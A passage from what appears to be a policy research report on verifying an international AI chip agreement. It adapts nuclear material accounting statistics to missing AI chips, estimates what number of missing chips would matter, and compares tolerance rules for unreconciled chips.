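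Inspectors therefore measure some of the items themselves. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) explains that they then multiply the average difference between the operator's figures and their own by the total number of items. The result, called the D statistic, estimates how much the operator's figures distort the balance. Subtracting D from MUF gives MUF-D, the inspectors' estimate of what is missing. In the example, D is −100 when the operator lies and zero when the operator is honest, so MUF-D is 100 in both cases. It is also 100 if the operator hides half the loss and lets the other half appear as MUF.

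Suppose the books list 100,000 chips and the operator claims to have found every one. Inspectors check 2,950 and can't find three. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 102 missing chips, but because three is a small number, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 300. The sample is good evidence that the operator's count was wrong, but inspectors would need to check the whole list to find out how many chips are missing.

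The normal distribution is a poor approximation here. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that false data can push D and MUF-D far from a normal distribution, and that detection probabilities based on one "can be far too optimistic". With 16 chips missing and 2,950 checks, there is a 62% chance that inspectors find none of the missing chips and their estimate is exactly zero. Each missing chip they do find adds 34 to the estimate.

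Inspectors must also decide whether to test D and MUF separately or only MUF-D. The IAEA's manual favors MUF-D because it is more likely to detect diversion. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) argues that inspectors would rather run the two tests separately, because they can then see at once where a problem comes from. Separate tests look better for chips. If the operator's own count disagrees with the books, likely explanations include clerical errors and theft by an employee. If the inspectors can't find chips that the operator claims to have counted, somebody may have lied to them.

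### Comparing claimed failures with a normal rate

An operator who wanted to divert chips could report them as failed instead of claiming they were still on site. The obvious test is whether the site reports more failures than expected.

At an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, the top of the range estimated earlier for boards that staff remove, 5,000 of 100,000 chips would be expected to fail each year. If chips fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69 chips. If that were the only uncertainty, a diversion of 227 chips would be detectable with 95% probability under the 3.29-sigma rule from plutonium accounting.

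But the inspectors don't know that the rate is exactly 5%. Suppose they know it to within half a percentage point, as one standard deviation. That adds an uncertainty of 500 chips, and the two combine to give

total sigma = √(69² + 500²) ≈ 505

The test would raise an alarm when reported failures exceeded the expected 5,000 by more than 1.645 × 505, or about 830. The detectable diversion would be 3.29 × 505, or about 1,660 chips.

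| Uncertainty in the failure rate | Total sigma | Detectable diversion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 chips | 227 chips |
| 0.1 percentage points | 121 chips | 400 chips |
| 0.5 percentage points | 505 chips | 1,660 chips |
| 1 percentage point | 1,002 chips | 3,300 chips |

This is a systematic error, like the badly calibrated scale's. Bonner and colleagues give the variance of a total of n measurements as n times the random variance plus n² times the systematic variance. Over five years, the chance variation at the example site would grow from 69 to 154 chips, while the error from the wrong rate would grow from 500 to 2,500. The detectable diversion would barely change, at about 1,650 chips a year. At a site ten times larger, it would be almost ten times larger.

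The hard part is knowing whether a failure rate measured on other chips applies to this site, which may have older chips, hotter rooms or a stricter rule for pulling boards out. More data on chip failures would be of limited help, because watching 1,900 chips for a year is enough to measure a 5% rate to within half a point, and there are plenty of chips to watch. If inspectors instead estimated the rate from the site's own history, an operator who had exaggerated failures from the start would have inflated the estimate.

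The operator also knows the site's true failure rate, which the inspectors don't. Suppose a well-cooled site has a true rate of 4.5%, or about 4,500 failures, and the alarm threshold is about 5,830 reported failures. The operator can report 1,300 working chips as failed, ship them elsewhere and stay below the threshold. A diverter of plutonium has to rely on favorable measurement errors, but a chip operator chooses the number to report. The real chance of detection could therefore be close to zero, even for a loss for which the formula gives a 50% chance of detection.

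None of this is necessary if operators have to produce every failed chip. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's rule that broken chips count as working, 5,000 failures should leave 5,000 boards to inspect, and the sampling formula applies to them. If 100 boards are missing, 148 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the gaps. The normal failure rate could be 3% or 7% without affecting the result, because the inspectors no longer use it.

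Some losses, such as thefts, leave no board behind, and inspectors could still compare those with a normal rate. If a site usually loses 100 chips a year this way and inspectors know that figure to within 50, total sigma is about 51 and the detectable diversion is about 170 chips, a tenth of the earlier figure. An unusually high failure rate would still be a sensible reason to visit one site before another.

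### Small losses that repeat

A diverter might take only a couple of chips each month. If a site honestly fails to reconcile two chips a month on average and a diverter takes two more every month, four unreconciled chips in one month is well within the site's normal range, but two dozen extra in a year is not.

One solution is to keep a running total. A plain running total has a weakness, which is that several good months build up a credit that can hide a later loss. Page's test removes the credit. Each month the inspectors add the number of unreconciled chips and subtract an allowance k, and if the total falls below zero they reset it to zero:

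new total = max(0, old total + chips this month − k)

The statistician E. S. Page published a test in 1954 for quality control in factories. It raises an alarm when a running total reaches a set level. *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure* (2013) reports that the test performs better than an ordinary cumulative sum when the timing and size of the change are unknown.

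Chips are counted rather than weighed, so the right version of the test is the one for counts. Astronomers use it to spot bursts of gamma rays, and *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022) gives the formula. For a normal average of λ and an increase by a factor of μ, the formula corresponds to an allowance of λ(μ − 1)/ln μ. If average losses double from two chips a month, the allowance is 2.9, or roughly 3.

The table compares Page's test, using an allowance of 3, with two simpler tests on this invented site. I set each alarm so that an honest site has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year.

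| Test | Alarm | Two extra chips every month: chance of an alarm within a year | Eight chips taken at once: chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month separately | 7 or more in a month | 48% | 100% |
| Page's test | Running total of 5 or more | 97% | 100% |
| The whole year together | 33 or more in the year | Over 99% | 45% |

Testing the yearly total is the best way to catch a steady trickle of diversion, as Avenhaus and Jaech's result predicts, but it can raise an alarm only at the end of the year and misses most thefts of a single server. Page's test is nearly as good at catching the trickle and will more likely than not raise an alarm within five months. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* points out that no test can be both the most sensitive and the quickest, so inspectors have to compare tests on the kinds of loss they fear.

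Bonner and colleagues compared 13 tests in simulations of a nuclear plant that closes its balance every month. No test was best against every pattern of loss, but Page's test was often among the best, either alone or in a pair with different allowances. Against a loss of 0.3 sigma every month for a year, testing each month separately gave a detection probability of 7%, while the pair gave 74%. When they doubled the systematic error, the pair's detection probability fell to 7 or 8%, and even the best possible test, designed with the pattern of loss known in advance, would have reached only 11%.

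A chip agreement would have the same difficulty if it misjudged the normal rate of loss. If ordinary losses at the hypothetical site average three chips a month instead of the assumed two, Page's test gives a false alarm in more than half of all years.

### False alarms across a thousand sites

Inspectors who test 1,000 honest sites every quarter, with a 5% false-alarm probability per test, should expect about 200 false alarms a year from 4,000 tests. Almost one site in five would have at least one false alarm that year. Running two tests each time, such as D and MUF, would nearly double the number of false alarms unless the inspectors made each test stricter. Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982) noted in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems* that frequent balances at nuclear plants require methods that control the overall false-alarm rate.

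The inspectors could limit false alarms to an average of one a year in 4,000 tests by raising the threshold from 1.645 sigma to 3.48. A loss would then have to reach 5.13 sigma for a 95% chance of detection. In the failure-rate example, the smallest diversion they could detect with that probability would rise from 1,660 chips to about 2,600.

A follow-up inquiry, which Avenhaus and Nakicenovic call a "second action level", is cheaper. An independent follow-up test with a 5% false-alarm probability would reduce the 200 false alarms to 10. But if a hot server room caused the first alarm, repeating the test on next month's failures would probably raise another false alarm. The follow-up should therefore be a different kind of check, such as a request to see the broken boards.

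Inspectors could also test a whole country at once. According to the Sandia National Laboratories document, dividing a plant into smaller areas helps to locate a drawn-out loss but does not improve the chance of detecting it. Suppose a country has 100 sites, each averaging four unreconciled chips a quarter without any diversion. The national total averages 400, with a standard deviation of 20. If the government takes one chip from each site, nobody would notice at any single site, but the national total rises by 100, or five standard deviations. The national test works well only if inspectors know the normal average precisely. If they know it only to within 10%, the chance of detecting the 100 missing chips falls from nearly 100% to about 72%.

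Random checks of serial numbers suffer much less from this problem. A chip that an inspector asks for is either there or not, so alarms come from real gaps in the register rather than chance. There may still be many alarms, but each one concerns a specific chip that the operator can look for.

### Batches, bell curves and opponents

Bonner and colleagues explain that nuclear balances follow a bell curve because each one combines many measurements, and years of experience support this. But counts of unreconciled chips are small whole numbers, and the chips go missing in groups. Suppose an honest site loses track of 16 chips a year on average. If it loses them one at a time, the usual threshold triggers an alarm at 23 chips, which the site will reach in about 6% of years. If each missing form covers a server of eight chips, the site averages two incidents a year, and three are enough for an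 alarm, which happens in 32% of years. If chips go missing in racks of 72, a single incident triggers an alarm, which happens in about 20% of years.

Inspectors could reduce these false alarms by counting incidents instead of chips. But then a diverter would prefer one large incident to several small ones, so inspectors would also need to investigate any incident above a certain size.

Batches matter less for the failure-rate test. If chips failed in groups of eight, the chance variation would rise from 69 to 195 chips, but the total standard deviation would rise only from 505 to 537.

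Grouping the checks by rack is a worse mistake, because it saves time but removes almost all of the test's power, at least against a diverter who takes whole racks. Suppose a diverter has removed two complete racks, or 144 chips, from a site with 1,389 racks. An inspector who opens 41 whole racks, which hold about 2,950 chips, has only a 6% chance of picking one of the two. Drawing 2,950 chips individually from all over the building would give a 99% chance of picking a missing chip.

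Nuclear inspectors also plan against an opponent. Under the IAEA's manual, they are to assume that any false figure is deliberate and to prepare for the worst combination. A data centre's operator has more choice than a plutonium diverter, however, because the operator decides which chips to list as failed, away for repair or in transit, while the diverter can't decide how large this year's measurement error will be.

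In the earlier example, about 300 chips were away for repair at any moment. If inspectors skipped selected chips that were at a workshop, an operator could hide diverted chips by listing them as under repair, without lowering the number of chips found at the site. Inspectors would therefore have to check each selected chip wherever the register lists it. They would also need the operator to submit the register before they drew the serial numbers, because an operator who saw the selection first could reclassify missing chips into whichever category was hardest to check.

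## How many missing chips would be enough to matter?

Sampling plans and alarm thresholds both need a target, the smallest loss that inspectors are trying to catch. For plutonium, that is the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, which comes from the physics of bombs. Chips have no critical mass. A single H100 could in principle carry out a large training run if its owner were willing to wait several decades. The number of chips that matters therefore depends on how much computing is dangerous and how long a diverter has:

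chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second from one chip × seconds available)

### Sixteen chips for two years

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, sets the most specific thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For models that existed before the treaty, it would ban further training, known as post-training, above 10^23 FLOP. Sets of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in declared facilities, but smaller sets could stay where they are.

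The number 16 is based partly on how quickly chips could reach these limits. Scher and colleagues assume that chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100 as 16-bit, and achieve half their top speed. One H100 then performs about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. This report adds the column for 10^23 FLOP, using the same assumptions.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (training ban) |
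|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |

With 16-bit arithmetic, every time in the table would double.

Scher and colleagues had other reasons for choosing 16. Few private individuals own that many H100s, so the limit would leave hobbyists alone. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They think inspectors could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They also say the limit might have to fall to eight.

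The post-training ban is the weak point because sixteen chips that nobody has to declare could reach its limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues discuss only the 10^22 and 10^24 limits when they justify the sixteen-chip figure.

They call reaching 10^24 FLOP with 16 chips "somewhat impractical" because it takes two years, but a treaty would make a two-year run more attractive. Long runs don't pay today because a rival can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, another paper from the institute, uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

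longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

Each term is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Each year, chips now deliver 1.37 times as much computing per dollar, software becomes three times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. That gives about 4.5 months. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes that their treaty would slow the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives 740 days. Sixteen chips need 731 days to reach the banned level, so they would reach it just in time.

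Sixteen chips is also the most that somebody may own without telling anyone, which is not quite the same as a significant quantity. Under the draft, an unknown number of people could legally keep that many, so the treaty would already accept some unmonitored computing power. It would be odd to treat 16 chips missing from a register of millions as a grave breach while ignoring 16 that were never on it. A single missing GB200 rack would matter more, because its 72 chips amount to about 165 H100-equivalents, which would reach the training ban's compute threshold in 71 days.

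### Candidates from 16 to 100,000

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger amount. It defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months, so that inspectors can oversee the most advanced AI without intruding on smaller projects. At the low end of that definition, two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

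Some proposals limit the computing speed of a site as well as the size of a training run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, would require licences for sites from 10^17 FLOP per second and ban those above 10^19. Those thresholds equal about 100 and 10,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets both thresholds ten times higher. Both proposals would ban training runs only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft.

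The largest training runs are bigger than most of these limits would suggest. The largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release, the largest run of late 2026 would be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, since developers rarely publish how much computing they use.

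The table compares these views over a fixed time of 117 days, or about four months, which is close to Rahman's limit for today's conditions. One H100 performs 10^22 FLOP in that time, so the number of chips needed is the total FLOP divided by 10^22. Each candidate is compared with a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The last column uses the sampling formula for random checks of serial numbers.

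| Missing H100-equivalents | What they correspond to | Missing per 100,000 worldwide | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest undeclared set in the draft treaty | 0.08 | 3.4 million |
| 100 | 10^24 FLOP in four months; licence level in *A Narrow Path* | 0.5 | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^25 FLOP in four months; licence level in *Keep the Future Human* | 5 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP in four months; ban level in *A Narrow Path* | 50 | 6,000 |
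| 50,000 | Grok 4's training run in four months | 250 | 1,200 |
| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP in four months; ban level in *Keep the Future Human* | 500 | 600 |

If the whole stock were in data centres of 100,000 H100-equivalents, there would be about 200 of them. Sixteen missing chips would average one for every 12 or 13 sites. At 1,000 checks per inspector a year, finding them would take about 3,400 inspectors, 12 times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. A target of 1,000 chips would take 60 inspectors. The illustrative ledger leaves 30 of 100,000 chips unreconciled, which would be about 6,000 across the whole stock. That falls between the rows for 1,000 and 10,000, so a loss the size of any of the three smallest candidates could go unnoticed even with honest bookkeeping.

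The table's denominator may be too large. Epoch AI estimates that if new chips take two quarters to enter service, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Measured against that total, the missing share would be about two-thirds higher than the table shows.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. This is convincing because ten thousand hidden chips can do the same work whether the world has 20 million others or 200 million. A target written as a share of the stock would avoid the need to choose a number of chips, but it would allow more chips to go missing as the stock grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If a world stock of 20 million chips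 grew at that rate, a tolerance fixed at 0.005% would rise from 1,000 chips to 4,000 in a year.

### What hidden chips are worth

These figures assume that the missing chips would work together as well as chips in a proper data centre, but they usually would not. For example, a thief who took one board from each of 1,000 sites would have 1,000 chips but would still have to connect them into a cluster.

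The largest discount is for chips in separate places. Chips training one model must keep exchanging updates to it, and ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. The usual remedy is to let each group train its own copy of the model for a while, then average the copies. The copies drift apart between averages, which wastes some of the work. In most of the runs that Rahman models, this drift alone wastes between 10% and 85% of the computing, so a thousand H100s in scattered groups might do the work of 150 to 900 in one building.

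This discount is shrinking. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer methods often cut the communication between copies up to 500-fold. *Agora* (2026) describes training a language model over the internet on machines that joined and left during the run. On the typical machine that did most of the work, communication took about half as long as computation.

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed the draft treaty's training limits by spreading a run over many small sites, and proposes limiting the memory of undeclared sets of chips as well as their speed. The draft's definition of a cluster includes both. But Rahman's model relies on experiments with fairly small AI models. As of May 2026, the largest published run of the main type it covers had used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the threshold for the draft's ban. *Verification for International AI Governance*,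 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes the worst case, that scattered training loses almost no efficiency, and concludes that an agreement would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

If scattered chips can work together, a significant quantity has to apply to the total a government or company is missing, not to each site. Sixteen chips missing from each of 60 sites would add up to 960, even though no site had lost more than the draft allows anyone to own.

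Mixing different types of chip reduces their usefulness less than one might expect. Rahman cites experiments that did this in one training run without making the model worse. Age matters little too, because few chips would fail during a two-year run.

Hidden chips also need electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than the 10 megawatts that 10,000 H100s need, though smelters and other factories also draw that much. A hundred H100s draw about 100 kilowatts, which is ordinary for a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Power records could help inspectors find hoards of the larger sizes in the table, but they would be almost useless for the smaller ones.

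Staff are probably a bigger obstacle than power. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers and interviews among the main ways to catch violations, and note that both depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A government could secretly employ a few of them, but any of them could change their mind during a two-year project.

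Together, the discounts justify raising a target several-fold, but not a hundredfold. A diverter who loses 85% of the computing by spreading chips across scattered sites needs about seven times as many chips, which would raise a target of 100 to roughly 700.

### Why the number will not stay fixed

Algorithms improve, so each year a developer needs less computing to train a model of a given ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of this yearly reduction. Epoch AI found that the computing needed halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 3, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4.

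If the computing needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, the work that takes 16 H100s today would take one H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so their treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

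These rates may be too high for a small hidden cluster. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains directly in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, using public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. But their runs were a thousand times smaller than the smallest run the draft treaty would monitor, so a diverter with 100 chips would probably see faster progress.

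The table shows how many H100s would do the work of 1,000 today, at each rate.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 667 | 296 | 132 |
| 1.9 (Patel and Han, small runs) | 530 | 150 | 42 |
| 3 (Scher and colleagues) | 333 | 37 | 4 |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 250 | 16 | 1 |

The estimates in the table rely on progress up to 2025, and progress may have sped up since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, examined how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text before post-training. The models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce errors, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. But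 the faster decline is a good reason not to base a fixed five-year target on the older estimates.

Measuring in H100-equivalents already allows for the speed of newer chips, but the same money buys more H100-equivalents each year. If computing per dollar keeps growing 1.37-fold a year, the price of 16 H100-equivalents today will buy 41 in three years. More hobbyists and small firms would then own sets above the draft's limit, which would be a reason to raise it, though better algorithms over the same period would be a reason to lower it.

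Somebody could also use missing chips to do harm without training a model. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and anybody can download many of them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Even the smallest candidate in the table may therefore be enough to run one copy of a large model.

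A larger hoard could run more copies of a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve around a billion users. Half of its fleet at the end of that year was roughly one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users, so 1,000 diverted H100-equivalents could serve more than a million people. Whether that matters depends on what the model can do. In 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that running existing models could do much to bring about superintelligence, but models have become far more capable since. They also argue that if a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, an agreement has to control running models as well as training them. In that case, no threshold based on training time would be low enough.

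For an agreement that only limits training, the significant quantity follows from the limit. A ban at 10^24 FLOP implies about 100 chips, and a ban at 10^25 implies about 1,000, before any allowance for scattered sites or better algorithms. The IAEA has kept its 8 kg figure for decades, but negotiators would have to revisit a figure for chips every year or two. Under the draft treaty, the director of the technical body could lower the 16-chip limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council on which the United States and China would each have a veto.

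## What level of unreconciled chips could an agreement accept?

No government has negotiated a tolerance for missing chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't set one, and Baker asks only that there not be "many" chips at undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and left what should trigger a response to a violation for later research. Any number is therefore a design option, and the options are easiest to compare when applied to one imaginary country.

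### Four rules for one country

The country has 1 million H100s, spread evenly over 1,000 sites, and the comparison covers five years. Nobody diverts any chips, but the country keeps records about as well as the site in the example ledger, so it fails to reconcile 30 of every 100,000 chips a year. That is 300 chips a year, or 1,500 in five years.

Under zero tolerance, every unreconciled chip is a suspected breach. A percentage rule accepts a share of the stock, and 0.1% would be 1,000 chips a year here. A fixed national ceiling is the same number for every country, such as 2,000 H100-equivalents in five years. A ceiling could also be based on the amount of computing that would matter. If an agreement banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a run of that size would take about 1,000 H100s four months, and a ceiling of 500 would limit a country's unreconciled chips to half that number.

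| Rule | Chips accepted in five years | Does the honest country stay within the limit? | Room left for diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | 0 | No, it loses about six chips a week | None |
| Half the amount that would matter | 500 | For 20 months | None after 20 months |
| Fixed national ceiling | 2,000 | Yes | 500 |
| 0.1% of the national stock a year | 5,000 | Yes | 3,500 |
| 15 chips at each site | 15,000 | Yes, at nearly every site | 13,500 |
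| 1% of the world's stock | About 200,000 | Yes | About 200,000 |

The limits in the last two rows are looser than they appear. Fifteen chips is one fewer than the draft treaty lets anyone keep undeclared, but 15 chips at each of 1,000 sites could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in four months, 15 times the ban's threshold. One percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents is a fifth of this country's total, and would be enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's in the same four months.

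Baker notes in a footnote that if inspectors split the search for missing chips into parts, the margin they accept in each part has to be smaller than the margin for the whole, or the margins add up to too much. If the country's total is to stay at 500, the average site can lose only half a chip in five years. A tolerance therefore has to apply to a national total. Even then, 20 countries of this size, each with a ceiling of 500, could lose 10,000 chips between them.

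The looser rules also have weaknesses. The 0.1% rule accepts more unreconciled chips as a country's stock grows. If this country's stock grew by 30% a year, the growth rate that CNAS (2023) cited for the AI chip market, the rule would accept about 9,000 chips over five years instead of 5,000. A fixed ceiling of 2,000 chips is more lenient for countries with smaller stocks, since it is 0.2% of this country's stock but 20% of the stock of a country with 10,000 chips.

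The ceiling based on the amount that would matter has the opposite problem, because it shrinks as algorithms improve. Even at the slow rate that Rahman assumes under a treaty, a ceiling of 500 chips would fall to 66 after five years. A country that lost 100 chips in the first year and none afterwards would still exceed it in about the fourth year. It would be unfair to call that a breach, so a lower ceiling should apply in full to new losses but lead only to more inspections of old ones.

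A count of missing chips also doesn't show how long they have been gone. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows inspectors that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a banned training run. They had declared data centres in mind, but the same calculation works for missing chips. At the speed assumed for the draft treaty's limits, 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 317 H100s running for a year. Someone who collected the honest country's 300 lost chips a year and ran them all in one cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP after 17 months and could complete nearly 12 such runs in five years. Under the 0.1% rule, the missing chips accepted over five years could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four-fifths of the compute used to train Grok 4.

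That is a worst case. In an honest country, most lost chips have been thrown away or left in storage, but inspectors can't tell that from the count. The amount an agreement would be accepting is better measured in chip-hours than in chips.

### The case for zero

Chips are countable items with individual serial numbers, and the IAEA expects the balance for countable items to close at zero. The draft treaty's 90-day registers and certified destruction rest on much the same assumption. The treaty has no running total, no expiry date and no category for chips that are unaccounted for.

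Scher and colleagues want strictness because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, and that a successful violation therefore "cannot be allowed to happen even once". A limit of zero also has practical advantages that don't depend on this belief. Negotiators don't have to agree on a normal rate of loss, and a diverter has no published allowance to stay under.

Cochran describes how a state could take plutonium by hiding the loss in the normal gap in a reprocessing plant's books. A state with a large plant could take enough for a bomb in about a month, and one with a pilot plant could do so in a year. Nuclear inspectors have to accept that gap, but negotiators of a chip agreement would be choosing to allow one.

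Accepting no unreconciled chips would create too many cases to handle. The honest country would have 300 unreconciled chips a year, and the world about 6,000, or 16 a day. Under the draft treaty, a government must acknowledge another's formal concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If governments raised a concern over every chip, officials would have time for little else. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Even if the 300 chips went missing in servers of eight, there would be about 37 incidents a year, nearly twice the limit.

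If every country breaks a rule every week, the rule's effect depends on which countries the others choose to accuse. The United States and China would each have many genuine discrepancies that they could cite against the other whenever relations were bad.

The draft isn't fully strict either, since it lets small sets of chips stay outside declared sites and asks countries to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales that could turn them into larger ones. Scher and colleagues considered formal registration of every such chip and decided against it, partly because they don't expect "all that many" loose chips to be unaccounted for once the larger clusters are recorded. That is close to Baker's wording. The two sides disagree more about which chips may be missing than about whether a few missing chips are acceptable.

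### The case for a tolerance

Honest operators will always have some gaps, for the same reasons that staff at Millstone could not find two fuel rods. Treating every gap as suspicious will eventually lead to a false accusation, which could have serious consequences under the draft treaty. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which may have to be pre-emptive under the draft. The treaty's deadlines are short partly in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling before they act.

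Baker's tolerance is based on a 2023 estimate that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. CNAS estimated that year that a frontier model would take thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and noted that fewer or older chips would work at greater cost and over a longer time. If agreements accepted just under 10,000 missing chips worldwide and divided them among countries in proportion to their chip stocks, the imaginary country would get about 500, or half a chip per site. This is the same ceiling as under the strictest non-zero rule in the table, although Baker's position sounds relaxed.

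False accusations may be less dangerous than they sound. Baker's review of American and Russian arms control lists many that didn't end a treaty. In 2001, for example, Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough stages of one type of missile under the START I treaty. The State Department announced that same year that the treaty's final limits had been met. Both countries could tolerate a disputed count because a few rocket stages made no difference to the military balance. This supports basing the tolerance for unreconciled chips on the number that would matter, but it also weakens the claim that every false alarm threatens the agreement.

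The other reply is that an agreement on chips would need to catch violations sooner. American officials accused Russia of developing a missile banned by another treaty about five years after development began, and Baker still thinks they probably caught it before Russia gained a substantial advantage. But a thousand H100s would need only four months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a government that asked questions only after unreconciled chips exceeded its tolerance could be too late.

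### Can accounting bear the weight?

A third view is that undeclared chips matter more than the tolerance for registered ones. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. The low end is 58 times the 5,000 that the 0.1% rule would accept, and the high end would make up most of China's AI computing power. An agreement could reconcile every registered chip and still miss all of these if their owners didn't declare them.

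Chip accounting can miss illicit use of computing power even when every chip is where it should be. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A remotely accessed chip can sit in a registered rack in Malaysia, with the right serial number, while somebody in another country decides what it computes. Accounting can't detect a banned training run on that chip, so an agreement would need to monitor what chips do as well as where they are. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips alone made up 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

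Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into preventing violations on registered chips, registering new chips, and finding hidden ones. The proposals they reviewed focus mostly on registered chips. They conclude that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, an agreement "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". They think a government that actively tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

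Nuclear history partly supports them. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under full IAEA safeguards. The serious cheating happened at undeclared sites. The IAEA investigated such sites in Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. It learned of those in the first three countries mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq inspectors had special powers after the Gulf War. On this record, inspectors who checked only declared accounts would have missed the sites in all four countries.

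But accounting may be the reason nobody tried to divert material from the declared plants. Iraq and Yugoslavia both planned to divert safeguarded material but never did. Accounting can deter diversion without ever detecting any, and a generous tolerance would weaken that deterrent. Deterrence also matters more for chips than for uranium, because a state that steals low-enriched uranium still has to enrich it further and build a weapon, while a stolen chip is already finished and needs only a server, a network and electricity.

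The size of the hidden stock also varies by country. If China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, Epoch's median estimate, a tolerance of 2,000 adds little to what it could do in secret. In a country with no smuggled chips, the registered ones are the easiest source of a secret cluster, so the same tolerance would matter much more. An agreement could reasonably focus mainly on searching for hidden chips in the first case and on checking registers in the second.

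Owners would also need time to declare what they have. Scher and colleagues plan to bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. They suggest that governments buy chips from owners, or subsidise electricity for those who move them to monitored sites. An agreement could start the running total for each cluster size only after its deadline. An owner who came forward before then would reduce the opening gap, so it would make no sense to count their chips as losses.

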